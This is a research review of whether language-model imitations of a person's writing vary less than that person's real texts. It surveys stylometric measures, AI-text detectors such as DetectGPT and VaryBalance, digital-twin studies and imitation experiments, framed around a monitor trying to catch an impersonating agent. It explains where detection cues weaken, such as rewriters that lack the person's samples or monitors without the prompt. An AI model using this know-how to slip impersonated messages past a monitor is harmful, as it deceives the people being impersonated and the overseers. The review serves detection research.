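These experiments measure how much the output varies when the same prompt is run repeatedly, whereas an impersonator supplies samples of someone's writing and changes the topic each time. The law of total variance applies here too, with prompts in place of authors. The variance across the messages is the average variance over repeated runs of each prompt, plus the variance of the prompts' averages. Collapse on repeated questions shows that the first part is small, but it is little evidence about the second.

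A completely collapsed model would give the same reply every time it got the same prompt. Its sentence lengths could still vary as much as Ellen's if it wrote hurried replies to urgent requests and careful ones to complaints, in the same proportions as she does. Another model might word its reply differently on every run but always average 14 words a sentence, which is Ellen's overall average. Of the two, only this second model would look too uniform when judged by variation in sentence length.

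The samples also change the starting probabilities in the preference formula. Suppose that, given Ellen's emails, the reference model makes "Quick one" 100 times as likely as "I hope you're well". If preference training favours the polite opening by a factor of 55, "Quick one" is still about twice as likely, and the imitations would switch between the two openings more often than Ellen does. If the samples made "Quick one" only 10 times as likely before preference training, the polite opening would end up more than 5 times as likely. The reward gap might also be smaller when the user asks for an imitation.

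Changing the topic strongly affects similarity scores. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to different requests, pairs from the same model scored 0.111 and pairs from different models scored 0.109. By this measure, a model's answers on different topics are hardly more alike than those of two different models. But the scores are based on sentence embeddings, which mainly reflect meaning, so the answers could still share a rhythm or punctuation habits that the scores miss.

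There is some reason to expect part of the collapse to carry over. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds that the samples tuned models produce from a distribution don't match their descriptions of it. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites evidence that such models settle on one answer, and do so more with each stage of training after the first. An impersonator who requests each email separately might run into the same problem. The model could correctly report that two in five of Ellen's emails are careful and still write all twenty in the hurried style.

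## Does low variation separate machine text from human text in general?

If a model wrote every email in the same hurried style, its emails would score alike on most style measures. Several research groups have tested whether machine text generally varies less than human text, mostly without asking the model to imitate anyone. They usually find that it does, although the size of the difference depends heavily on the measure. Most of them also compare one model with many people, and a group's writing normally varies more than that of its typical member.

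### Guessing the author's traits

Varadarajan, Giorgi and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistent Lack of Variance of Psychological Factors Expressed by LLMs*, tried to detect machine text without labelled examples. They used existing models to estimate 13 traits of each text's supposed author: age, gender, empathy, five personality traits such as agreeableness, and five traits that other researchers had extracted from word use on social media. They then represented each text as a point in 13-dimensional space.

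The program then linked each text to its ten nearest neighbours and split the network into two groups, a method called spectral clustering. This can separate a dense core from a looser ring around it, the pattern expected if machine texts all sound like an average person. The program measured each group's width as the average distance of its texts from the group's centre, then labelled the wider group human and the narrower one machine.

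The texts included hotel reviews, student essays and six genres from RAID, a large benchmark for AI-text detectors. The results are F1 scores, which combine precision *P* (the share of flagged texts that a machine wrote) with recall *R* (the share of machine texts that the program flagged):

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

For comparison, Varadarajan and colleagues applied the same clustering to the frequencies of the 10,000 most common words and to 13 random combinations of those frequencies.

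| Texts | 13 traits | 13 random combinations | 10,000 word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| English essays | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| News | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Books | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Scientific abstracts | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Reddit posts | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Arabic essays | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Hotel reviews | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Wikipedia | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

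About half the texts in each row came from machines, so a program that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67. Using the traits, the program beat that F1 score only on film reviews, English essays and news, and only barely on news. For Reddit posts, its precision was 0.50 and its recall 1.00, the same as flagging everything. Its precision and recall imply that it correctly labelled about 80% of film reviews, 64% of books and 53% of Wikipedia articles. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia is difficult because many people edit each article, which gives the human text an averaged voice too.

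The psychological traits beat the random combinations in every row. Compared with the full set of word frequencies, they did better in four rows, worse in four and equally well in one, so they have no clear advantage.

These scores are also an imperfect test of variation. The program can cluster the texts by any difference between the two kinds, including a difference in their averages, and it uses spread only to decide which group to label human. The experiment's RAID texts came from GPT-4 with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Sampling at an ordinary temperature would have added variety and might have made the same model's text harder to pick out.

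Text length may also have contributed. *Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts Generated by Humans* (Zanotto and Aroyehun, 2025) reports the average length of RAID texts with standard errors, which imply a standard deviation of about 320 words for the human texts and about 90 for those GPT-4 generated with greedy decoding. Trait estimates from very short texts are noisy, and this noise alone would spread out the human points.

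The trait models estimate personality and empathy poorly. Their estimates correlate at 0.86 with people's real ages, but only at 0.35 to 0.43 with personality scores and 0.26 with empathy, which means they account for about 7% of the variation in measured empathy. A detector can still use such estimates if they differ between human and machine text, but the results are poor evidence that machines express a narrower range of personalities.

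### Short stories and Burrows' Delta

In *Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing*, O'Sullivan (2025) used Burrows' Delta, a measure much closer to ordinary authorship work. It compares two texts by how often they use the most common words in a collection, because these depend less on topic than rarer words do. This study used the top 100.

The analyst first calculates each word's share of each text. The next step is to subtract the word's average share across the collection and divide by its standard deviation, which gives a z-score. Without this step, "the" would dominate the result simply because it is so frequent. Delta is the average absolute difference between the two texts' z-scores:

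Δ(*A*, *B*) = (1/*n*) Σ |*z*ᵢ(*A*) − *z*ᵢ(*B*)|

Here is an invented example with three words instead of 100.

| Word | Average share | Standard deviation | Share in *A* | Share in *B* | z-scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5.0% | 1.0 | 6.0% | 4.5% | 1.0 and −0.5 | 1.5 |
| and | 3.0% | 0.5 | 2.5% | 2.8% | −1.0 and −0.4 | 0.6 |
| but | 0.5% | 0.2 | 0.7% | 0.4% | 1.0 and −0.5 | 1.5 |

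Delta is (1.5 + 0.6 + 1.5)/3, or 1.2. A lower value means a more similar style.

O'Sullivan applied this to an existing collection of stories about a human who falls in love with an artificial human. It contained 250 stories by people recruited online, 80 by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 50 by Meta's Llama 3. Each story answered one of the same two prompts. O'Sullivan calculated Delta for every pair of stories, then drew a tree that joins the most similar texts first and a map that places similar texts close together.

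Each model's stories formed a tight cluster, and GPT-4's was tighter than GPT-3.5's. The human stories spread over a much wider area, with a few GPT-3.5 stories among them. This is evidence that the models' use of common words varied little from story to story. But it comes from reading two diagrams, and all three models are now old. The stories were also short (150 to 500 words for the human writers), so a good deal of the variation in word frequency is due to chance.

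The larger difficulty is that the human cluster contains many people. O'Sullivan attributes its width partly to the diversity of individual styles, whereas each model has only one style. In Ellen and Tom's invented office, the pooled semicolon counts had a variance of 19, compared with 18.5 for Ellen alone and 1.5 for Tom. A model with a variance of 10 would have about half the variance of the office, but it would vary too little to pass as Ellen and much too widely to pass as Tom. Testing whether GPT-4 is more uniform than a single person would require dozens of stories from each writer.

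### The result depends on the measure

Larger collections give conflicting results even on whether machine text varies less than human text in general. Zanotto and Aroyehun compared 11 models with human writers on 467,985 RAID texts, using ten features such as sentence length, type-token ratio and the depth of grammatical nesting. The models varied less than people on these features, and the newer models resembled one another. But one of the ten features was text length, which varied far more among the human texts. When they used style embeddings instead, the chat models varied about as much as people did, and more than the versions without chat training.

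Their index of variability is the standard deviation of the texts' distances from the centre. A weakness of this measure is that it would be zero if every text were equally far from the centre, however far apart the texts were from each other.

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the same style embeddings to measure variance across stories directly, and found that post-training reduced it. They took human stories from *The New Yorker*, a writing workshop and a website where anyone can publish. They then gave four versions of OLMo, from the base model to the fully post-trained one, the first 40% to 90% of a story and had them write the rest. The human endings differed in style from one source to another. In the final version's endings, that difference was over 90% smaller.

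Those prompts contained a large part of each story, and the model still drifted towards one style. That gives some reason to expect the same when a prompt contains someone's emails. However, the model was told to continue the story, not to match the writer's style, and all four versions belong to one model family. The difference the model lost was also between groups of writers, so the result does not show how much several stories by one writer would have varied.

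### Digital twins

In survey research, a digital twin is a model that answers questions as a particular real person would, using extensive information about that person. This task is closer to impersonation than writing a story is, although the output is mostly ratings and choices rather than prose.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the largest direct comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Their participants had already answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers created a digital twin of each person by putting all of that person's answers, about 128,000 characters, into a prompt for GPT-4.1. The people and their twins then answered the same questions in 19 new studies, which covered 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job.

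For each of 164 outcomes, Peng and colleagues compared the standard deviation of the people's answers with that of the twins' answers. The twins' was lower in 154 of them, or 93.9%. These standard deviations measure how much answers differ from person to person or from twin to twin. If Ellen rates her trust in hiring software at 2 out of 7 and Tom rates his at 6, their twins might answer 3 and 5. The twins would be too similar to each other, but their answers would not show whether Ellen's twin is more consistent than Ellen from one day to the next.

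The twins' answers partly reflected the individuals they imitated. Across participants, the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's averaged 0.197, compared with 0.145 when the prompt contained only 14 demographic facts and 0.080 when it contained no personal information. The twins' answers differed from their humans' by 0.252 on average, but from the generic model's by only 0.175, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 1. Peng and colleagues conclude that personal information moves the model's answers closer to the person's, but not close enough. Even a perfect twin would show part of the 0.252 difference, because people do not always give the same answer twice.

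Changing the model helped little. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, but the best correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 at temperature zero. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) likewise finds that twins can reproduce average effects but reveal little about which people differ from the average, and that newer models do not reliably fix this.

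Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) report a more favourable result in *Synthetic Personalities*. They built twins of 500 participants in a long-running German household survey, and their best correlation was 0.590, on 183 questions that they had kept out of the prompts. These questions came from the same survey as the information in the prompts, whereas Peng and colleagues designed new studies, so the German twins may have had more closely related answers to draw on.

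### Matching the spread without matching the person

Giving the twins' answers a realistic spread would not necessarily make the twins better copies. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) illustrate this with a thought experiment in *Item-Mean Surrogates*. Suppose the twins' answers to a question have exactly the right average and spread, and someone then assigns each person another person's twin. The average and spread stay the same, but a twin's answer no longer helps predict the answer of the person it is paired with.

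Ahn and colleagues reanalysed four public datasets, including the one from Peng and colleagues. For the typical question, the standard deviation of the model's answers was 63% of the human figure in Peng's dataset, 58% and 49% in two others, and 99% in a political survey. Low variation is therefore common but not universal. In all four datasets, predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than using the model, even in the political survey, where the model nearly matched the human spread.

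They then separated real differences between people from inconsistency. In one dataset, 2,058 people had answered some questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. Of the variation around each question's average, 61.2% was stable and the rest was noise. The stable part consists of two pieces:

- **A general tendency**, such as giving higher ratings than most people on nearly everything, accounted for 6.4 percentage points.
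- **Reactions to particular questions**, such as liking jazz but disliking coriander, accounted for 54.8 points.

The model recovered about a third of the first piece but only a tenth of the second. People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of the second, so most of what the model missed was predictable.

Fine-tuning can bring a model's spread closer to the human level while making it less accurate. Peng and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers. Ahn and colleagues found that this training raised the model's typical spread from 63% to 93% of the human level, but reduced the variation it recovered in people's reactions to particular questions from 4.31 percentage points to 1.71. The twins differed more from each other, but mostly in ways that did not match the differences between the real participants. A normal spread therefore gives a monitor only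 weak evidence that a text is genuine, even in a setting where a narrow spread would be suspicious.

Reactions to particular questions are the closest thing in these studies to variation within one person, but they are still different from how much Ellen's emails vary from one to another. A twin could fail to match her reactions because its answers vary too little from question to question, or because they vary as much as hers but on the wrong questions.

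### Detectors that rewrite the text

Some detectors measure how much a text changes when it is rewritten, while others make only small changes to it. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential test of the second kind. A model tends to produce wording to which it assigns high probability, so most small changes to its own text should lower that probability. People don't choose their words by the model's probabilities, so a small change to human text may raise or lower its probability.

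DetectGPT deletes two-word stretches until it has removed about 15% of the words, and a second model fills the gaps. It repeats this, typically 100 times, and calculates

*d* = ln *p*(original) − average of ln *p*(changed versions)

where *p* is the probability under the model that may have written the text. If the original scores −120 and the changed versions average −131, *d* is 11, which points towards the model. A value near zero points towards a person. Mitchell and colleagues also divide *d* by the standard deviation of the changed versions' scores, which improves the results slightly. On fake news articles by GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, DetectGPT reached an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method of its kind.

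The method needs the suspected model's probabilities, which many commercial chatbots do not provide. Even knowing the model may not be enough, because a prompt changes the probabilities, and a detector that has not seen the prompt will calculate the wrong ones (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Learn-to-Distance*). An impersonator's prompt would contain Ellen's emails, which make her favourite phrases probable. Without those emails, the monitor's copy of the model might give the same phrases low probabilities, leading the monitor to mistake them for human writing.

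#### VaryBalance step by step

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Variation is the Key*, avoid the need for the original model's probabilities. Their detector, VaryBalance, measures change under rewriting, which is usually greater for human text, by comparing perplexities:

1. A language model rewrites the text several times, with the instruction "Revise this text".
2. A second, smaller model calculates the logarithm of the perplexity for the original, *L*₀, and for each rewrite, *L*ᵢ.
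3. The detector averages the squared gaps between the rewrites and the original: *M* = (1/*n*) Σ (*L*ᵢ − *L*₀)².
4. It sets a sign *s*, which is +1 if the original is less predictable than its rewrites on average and −1 if it is more predictable.
5. It calculates a score, and a higher score points towards a human author.

The paper places the brackets in the score differently in its two variants. The form that fits its explanation is

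score = exp(*s* × *M*) × *L*₀

Suppose an email has an *L*₀ of 3.0 and its three rewrites have values of 2.5, 2.4 and 2.6. The squared gaps average 0.257 and the sign is positive, so the score is exp(0.257) × 3.0, or about 3.9. A chatbot's email might have an *L*₀ of 2.2 and rewrites at 2.3, 2.25 and 2.2. Its squared gaps average 0.004 and the sign is negative, so the score stays at about 2.2.

In a preliminary test on 400 pairs of human and machine answers to the same questions, *M* averaged about 0.34 for the human answers and 0.009 for the machine answers. In the main tests on Reddit posts, the AUC was 0.91 for posts by Grok, 0.95 for Qwen and 0.99 for GPT-4o-mini. With a variant for informal text, the AUCs were 0.93, 0.99 and 0.99.

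Much of this success comes from *L*₀, the log perplexity of the original text, which requires no rewriting. On a set of Reddit posts, *L*₀ alone reached an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.969 for VaryBalance. On student essays, both scored 0.999. Rewriting helped most with texts that a model had already rewritten, where it raised the AUC from 0.812 to 0.910.

VaryBalance detects the gap between an original text and its rewrites as a group, so the "variation" in the paper's title also doesn't mean variety among texts. Using more rewrites made little difference, probably because the rewrites of one text all have similar perplexities.

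#### Other ways to measure the change

*StyleDecipher* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2025) compares a text with its rewrite by how many word sequences they share, how many edits separate them, and how similar their embeddings are. A classifier trained on labelled examples combines these measures. Its average AUC was 0.893 on news, code, essays and restaurant reviews by GPT-3.5. An earlier detector that counts the edits made in rewriting reached 0.871, and DetectGPT reached 0.656.

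Zhou and colleagues explain geometrically why these methods work. They treat every possible text as a point in space, where everything a model can write lies on a flat surface. Rewriting moves a text to the nearest point on that surface and then adds a small random step. Machine text is already on the surface, so it moves only by the small step, while human text starts off the surface and moves farther. If human writing also lay entirely on the surface, this difference would disappear.

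Under this account, an imitation of Ellen should still change very little when rewritten, because the model generates the text whatever the prompt. That depends on the rewriter preserving her writing habits. A rewriter that has never seen her emails might replace her clipped sentences with its own default style in both the imitation and the real email, and both would then change a lot. VaryBalance's tests on machine-rewritten human text are a rough guide, since such text keeps some of a person's wording. Its AUC on that text was between 0.82 and 0.91, depending on the model, so the cue was weaker but still present.

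### Many people or one

The low spread among twins shows that a model fails to reproduce how much people differ from one another. It could still imitate one person well, particularly someone whose style is close to its default.

Differences between authors can shrink when people edit AI drafts. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) compares texts that people wrote alone, drafts from a model, and the same drafts after people had edited them towards their own style. Across different people, the model's drafts were the most alike, the edited drafts less so, and the texts written alone the least. An edited text also resembled other people's edited texts more than its editor's own unaided writing. If Ellen and Tom both edit chatbot drafts, their emails may therefore become hard to tell apart.

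An experiment with novels comes closer to separating variety across people from variety within one person. Wilkens (2026), in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, had GPT-5 write opening chapters and measured how alike they were by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. When the prompt asked only for the first chapter of a literary novel, the average similarity was 0.682. Wilkens then used a longer prompt that asked for originality and planning and included one of 233 short biographies of imaginary authors, each modelled on a real novelist. The average similarity across the 1,400 chapters written this way was 0.580. For 258 human novels that had won or been shortlisted for major prizes, the average was 0.635.

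By this measure, GPT-5 was more varied than the novelists as a group when the prompts asked it to write as many different people. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because Wilkens represented each long human novel by an average over its parts, and averaging tends to make texts look more alike. Comparing the two kinds of prompt avoids this problem and shows that much of the model's uniformity came from asking for every chapter in the same way.

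Chapters that shared a biography had an average similarity of 0.71, well above the 0.580 for the whole set. Some increase is natural, since novels by one person should resemble each other more than novels by different people. Wilkens could not calculate the comparable human figure, the similarity between novels by the same author, because too few authors appeared more than once in the prize collection.

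## When a model imitates one person, does it vary less than that person?

Answering this question requires many texts by each person imitated. *Decoding AI Authorship* (Alsadhan, 2026) compared models' imitations of Walt Whitman, William Wordsworth, Donald Trump and Barack Obama with hundreds or thousands of real texts by each man. The imitations varied less than the real texts on nearly every measure, although the experiment's design probably caused some of the difference.

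### Four famous writers

Alsadhan took 300 poems by each poet and 3,000 tweets by each politician, and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each write the same number of imitations at a temperature of 1.0. In a one-sentence prompt, Alsadhan asked for a poem or tweet "exclusively in the style of" the author on a given topic. The prompt contained no samples, so the models had to rely on what they had learned about these men in training.

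The perplexity of every text comes from GPT-2 Large, a much older model. The table gives the median for each source, with the interquartile range in brackets. This range is the width of the band containing the middle half of the texts. It measures spread, as the standard deviation does, but a few extreme texts hardly affect it.

| Author imitated | His own texts | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
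|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitman | 82.10 (48.83) | 58.74 (28.85) | 69.16 (34.78) | 83.47 (22.63) |
| Wordsworth | 110.80 (52.74) | 61.91 (31.55) | 99.95 (47.12) | 111.29 (33.41) |
| Trump | 65.27 (59.51) | 38.32 (21.98) | 52.18 (22.68) | 31.92 (13.35) |
| Obama | 63.83 (55.97) | 27.60 (19.58) | 25.42 (16.04) | 17.92 (7.79) |

All twelve sets of imitations have a narrower range than the imitated author's own texts. Claude's imitations of Whitman fit the hypothesis best, with almost the same median as his poems but less than half the spread. Its imitations of Wordsworth also match his median, with a range about a third narrower.

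The study includes seven measures besides perplexity. Three are readability formulas based on sentence and word length. The other four are scores for analytic language, authenticity, emotional tone and "Clout" (meant to reflect confidence and status) from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that counts words in psychological categories. Comparing all eight measures across the twelve sets gives 96 comparisons, and the imitations had the narrower range in 89 of them. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because the readability formulas overlap heavily and tend to give similar results.

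The Whitman pattern also appears in several of the 89. On a reading-ease scale, for example, Trump's tweets had a median of 66.74 and a range of 36.89. The medians for GPT-4o and Gemini were within about two points of his, but their ranges were only 18.24 and 18.74.

All seven exceptions involve the poets, and six of them are Clout scores. Whitman's Clout range was 47.88, and the models' ranges when imitating him were between 49.22 and 53.93. Wordsworth's was 32.87, and the models' were between 37.22 and 47.07. The seventh exception is the reading ease of Gemini's Wordsworth imitations, which had a range of 20.11 against his 18.01 and almost the same median. Gemini also came close to his median and range on the other two readability formulas. A monitor that measured only readability would have found little difference between these imitations and Wordsworth's poems.

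### Other reasons for the narrow spread

The prompts did little to make the models' output vary. Alsadhan confined the generated tweets to economics and healthcare, so each model answered thousands of nearly identical requests. This is close to measuring spread over repeated runs of the same prompt, where mode collapse has its full effect. Alsadhan aimed to match the topics of the human texts, but describes no filter that removed tweets on other subjects from the politicians' own sets. Staff may also have written some of those tweets, in which case the human spread combines several people's habits.

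The poems are a fairer comparison, because the imitations took their topics from the original poems. Average lengths were also similar, at about 200 words for the poets and 190 to 250 for the models. But the study does not report how much the lengths varied. If the poets wrote more very short and very long poems than the models did, that alone would widen the poets' spread.

Spread also tends to shrink as the median falls. The tweets Claude wrote as Obama had a median perplexity of 17.92, and perplexity cannot go below 1, so there was little room for a wide range. Dividing each range by its median roughly corrects for this, much as the coefficient of variation does for a standard deviation.

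| Author imitated | His own texts | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitman | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Wordsworth | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Trump | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Obama | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.43 |

Most of the gaps are smaller when measured by relative spread. GPT-4o's imitations of Wordsworth now vary slightly more than his poems, and Gemini's vary about as much. The other ten sets still vary less, with Claude's relative spread at 46% to 63% of the human figure. The LIWC scores have a similar problem at the top of their scale, which ends at 100. GPT-4o's imitations of Obama had a median tone score of 96.74, so half of them had only about three points in which to vary.

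The study's significance tests compare the positions of the distributions, not their widths. Still, with 300 poems from each source, chance is unlikely to explain the halved range. Two limitations are more serious: all three models date from 2024, and the prompts gave only a famous name and a topic, which is not how anyone would use a chatbot to impersonate a colleague.

### What the classifiers could use

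Alsadhan also trained three types of classifier to distinguish each author's texts from one model's imitations of him. One was BERT, a neural network that takes the text itself as input. The other two used XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. One of these took the eight measures as input, and the other took weighted word frequencies. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Accuracy for the poets | Accuracy for the politicians |
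|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.2% to 97.4% | 94.6% to 97.4% |
| XGBoost, eight measures | 88.6% to 96.0% | 84.2% to 96.2% |
| XGBoost, word frequencies | 81.5% to 92.1% | 80.5% to 93.9% |

These results don't establish that the classifiers detected the imitations by their low variation. The classifiers judged one text at a time, so they could have used any average difference between the imitations and the real texts. With the tweets, the classifiers based on BERT and word frequencies could also have used the topic.

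Perplexity was the most useful of the eight measures in seven of the twelve pairings. It was less useful for Claude's imitations of the two poets, where the median perplexities matched, ranking fourth for Whitman and third for Wordsworth. Tone ranked first for both. Claude's imitations of Whitman were noticeably more cheerful than the originals, with a median tone score of 71.91 against 51.47, and the classifier still reached 96.0%.

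A rough calculation shows that a narrow spread reveals little about a single text. Suppose perplexity follows a normal distribution with the same average for Whitman and Claude, and Whitman's standard deviation is 2.16 times Claude's, the ratio of their interquartile ranges. The best rule then attributes a poem to Claude if it lies within 1.4 of Claude's standard deviations from the average. This rule correctly identifies 84% of Claude's poems but also attributes 48% of Whitman's to Claude, so it is right about 68% of the time. With a set of poems, a monitor could compare the standard deviations directly, and by the earlier formula it would need about 15 poems from each source.

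### Varied messages in a repetitive set

Zeng and Nini's measurements suggest that a model's imitations vary more than the person's own writing. GPT-4o's imitations had a higher type-token ratio, entropy and compressed size than the target authors' own emails, text messages and tweets. This held for all four ways of prompting the model, from a one-sentence instruction to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and five versions and then chose among them.

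Zeng and Nini explain that individuals naturally repeat themselves because they return to favourite words and constructions. The choice of source texts could also explain the result. All the imitations in a genre were rewrites of one text, so the whole result depends on three source texts. If those three happened to have a rich vocabulary, the rewrites would have kept some of it.

For text messages and tweets, GPT-4o rewrote a string of many messages all at once. The rewritten strings were more diverse than the targets' own strings, but a human had supplied the changes of subject. An agent that composes each message from a fresh prompt doesn't have these to follow.

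Higher entropy is also compatible with the lower perplexity in most of Alsadhan's sets, because a text can contain many different words even if each one is predictable in its context.

A model can avoid repetition within a message and still repeat itself from one message to the next. Suppose Ellen writes five emails of 10 words each. Each email contains 8 different words, and the five together contain 30. Her type-token ratio is 0.8 for each email and 30/50, or 0.6, for the set. A model's five emails might each contain 10 different words but only 15 altogether. Its ratio would be higher than Ellen's for each email, at 1.0, but half of hers for the set, at 0.3.

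Alsadhan reports type-token ratios for whole sets of texts.

| Author imitated | His own texts | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitman | 0.115 | 0.102 | 0.082 | 0.054 |
| Wordsworth | 0.110 | 0.090 | 0.078 | 0.052 |
| Trump | 0.090 | 0.025 | 0.011 | 0.028 |
| Obama | 0.092 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.016 |

Trump's 3,000 tweets contain about 5,000 different words, while Gemini's 3,000 imitations contain about 630, despite being slightly longer in total. Much of this gap may come from confining the models to two policy areas. The gap is far smaller for the poems, where the imitations' topics were closer to the originals'. GPT-4o's ratio of different words to total words is 11% below Whitman's when it imitates him, though Claude's is less than half of Whitman's.

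In one study, GPT-4o's writing varied more within a text than that of the people it imitated, and in the other it varied less across a set of texts. The results are compatible, but the studies used different prompts and different people, and neither measured both kinds of variety on the same texts.

### Phrases that people reuse

Some repetition across messages is characteristic of the person. Ellen may ask for favours in the same four words every time, and a good imitation would have to do the same. Gupta and Ishihara tested for this with the Jaccard score, which is the number of three-word sequences that two sentences share, divided by the number of distinct three-word sequences in both combined.

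One model wrote "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part", where the reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part". The first sentence has eight three-word sequences and the second has seven. Five appear in both, which leaves ten distinct sequences, so the score is 5/10, or 0.5.

The researchers averaged the highest phrase-reuse score for each of the 100 reviewers. The average was 0.330 when they compared three of a person's reviews with three others by the same person on different products. When they compared each imitation with its samples, five of the six models had lower averages, from 0.089 to 0.294. Gemini 3 Pro scored above 0.90 because it copied whole sentences, even when the prompt told it not to. The same instruction reduced GPT-5.2 Pro's score from 0.294 to 0.095.

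Comparing three reviews with three others offers more chances of a close match than comparing three with one, which raised the human figure. This could explain the small gap for DeepSeek 3.2, which scored 0.28 to 0.29, but probably not the large gap for GPT-5.2, which scored about 0.15.

These scores compare each imitation with the samples it came from, so they don't measure how often the imitations repeat one another. A model could use its own stock phrases in every message instead of Ellen's, so a monitor would have to measure the two kinds of repetition separately. A model that copies from the samples, as Gemini did, would probably show a third pattern, because the same copied sentences could turn up in several messages if it used the same samples each time.

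### Why the plot is weak evidence

Gupta and Ishihara also mapped all the reviews with t-SNE, which reduces a style embedding's many numbers to two coordinates. Reviews by Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro covered about as wide an area as the human reviews, while those by Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek 3.2 formed tighter clusters. Taken at face value, this means four of the six models varied about as much as people.

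But t-SNE does not preserve spread. It aims to keep each text near its closest neighbours, and it starts by calculating how likely text *i* would be to pick text *j* as a neighbour:

*p*(*j* | *i*) ∝ exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ² / 2*σ*ᵢ²)

Here *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the two texts. The program sets *σ*ᵢ separately for each text so that every text has about the same effective number of neighbours. Suppose two clusters are alike except that texts are typically 1 unit apart in the first and 10 units apart in the second. The second cluster gets *σ* values ten times as large, all the probabilities come out the same, and the two clusters may appear the same size on the map. This is why the tight clusters for Grok and DeepSeek are weak evidence of low variability.

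The map also combines 100 reviewers, so it mixes the variation within each reviewer's writing with the differences between reviewers. The researchers chose them for their consistency, so a model that varied as much as these reviewers might still vary less than ordinary people.

The study's data would allow a better test. Each model wrote four reviews in each person's style, so the average distance between those four could be compared with the average distance between the person's own six reviews. The paper does not report that comparison.

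### The nearest thing to a direct test

*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) comes closer to a test of this for ordinary people. It used posts by 50 bloggers from the early 2000s. A model summarised some of each blogger's posts in neutral language, and Qwen 3 32B, an open model, then wrote new posts from the summaries. It did this under four conditions: with no information about the blogger, with five sample posts, with a written profile of the blogger's style, or with samples and measurements that contrasted the blogger with others.

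Sawant used LUAR, a style embedding trained on Reddit posts, to measure how similar the posts were. A similarity of 1 means two sets of posts are indistinguishable by this measure.

| What the comparison pairs | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Real posts by one blogger | 0.756 |
| Real posts by different bloggers | 0.626 |
| Generated posts for one blogger | 0.932 |
| Generated posts for different bloggers | 0.858 |

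By this measure, the model's posts imitating two different bloggers were more alike than two sets of posts by one real blogger. In a smaller test on ten bloggers, posts by another open model, GLM-4 32B, had an average similarity to each other of 0.839, also above the human figure.

These numbers probably exaggerate the effect. The paper does not fully explain which generated posts it paired. It reports scores for groups of five posts, and each method produced only five posts per blogger, so the 0.932 may compare different methods writing about the same five subjects. The figure for different bloggers avoids that problem, but every prompt asked for two or three paragraphs, while the real posts varied far more in length, averaging 207 words with a standard deviation of 189.

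The embedding may also place all machine text close together because of shared features, and so miss some of its variety. However, Sawant (2026) reports in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* that LUAR could be used to identify which blogger a generated post was meant for, with an AUC of 0.918. This is evidence that the embedding captures some differences between imitations, though if posts for the same blogger shared topics, that could have contributed to the result.

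These imitations were less similar to their targets than two random bloggers were to each other, so their average style was wrong. A monitor would hardly have needed to measure how much they varied to catch them.

Other studies of ordinary writers did not test whether a model varies less than the person it imitates. *Catch Me If You Can?* tested imitations of everyday authors in news, emails, forums and blogs, but it evaluated how well each text fitted its author's style, not how much the imitations differed from one another (*Catch Me If You Can?*, 2025). *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* compares variety across people, and its participants were not impersonating anyone.

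No published study seems to have directly compared the variation in an ordinary person's writing with the variation in imitations matched for topic and length. Such a study could be small. With five real and five imitated messages per person, the log ratio of their standard deviations has a standard error of about 0.5. Averaging over 50 people reduces this to about 0.07 if the true ratio is similar for everyone, enough to detect an average reduction in spread of about 18%. PersonalBench already has that many bloggers and posts.

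### People who write consistently

Gupta and Ishihara found that models imitated consistent reviewers best. They ranked 100 reviewers by how far apart each person's six reviews were, and again by how far the imitations were from that person's reviews. The correlation between the two rankings, which would be 1 if they were identical and about 0 if they were unrelated, was 0.66 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.51 for Claude Opus, 0.45 for GPT-5.2 Pro, 0.39 for GPT-5.2 and 0.38 for Grok 4.1 Fast. The correlation for DeepSeek 3.2, 0.23, was not statistically significant. Reviewers with unusual styles were not reliably harder or easier to imitate.

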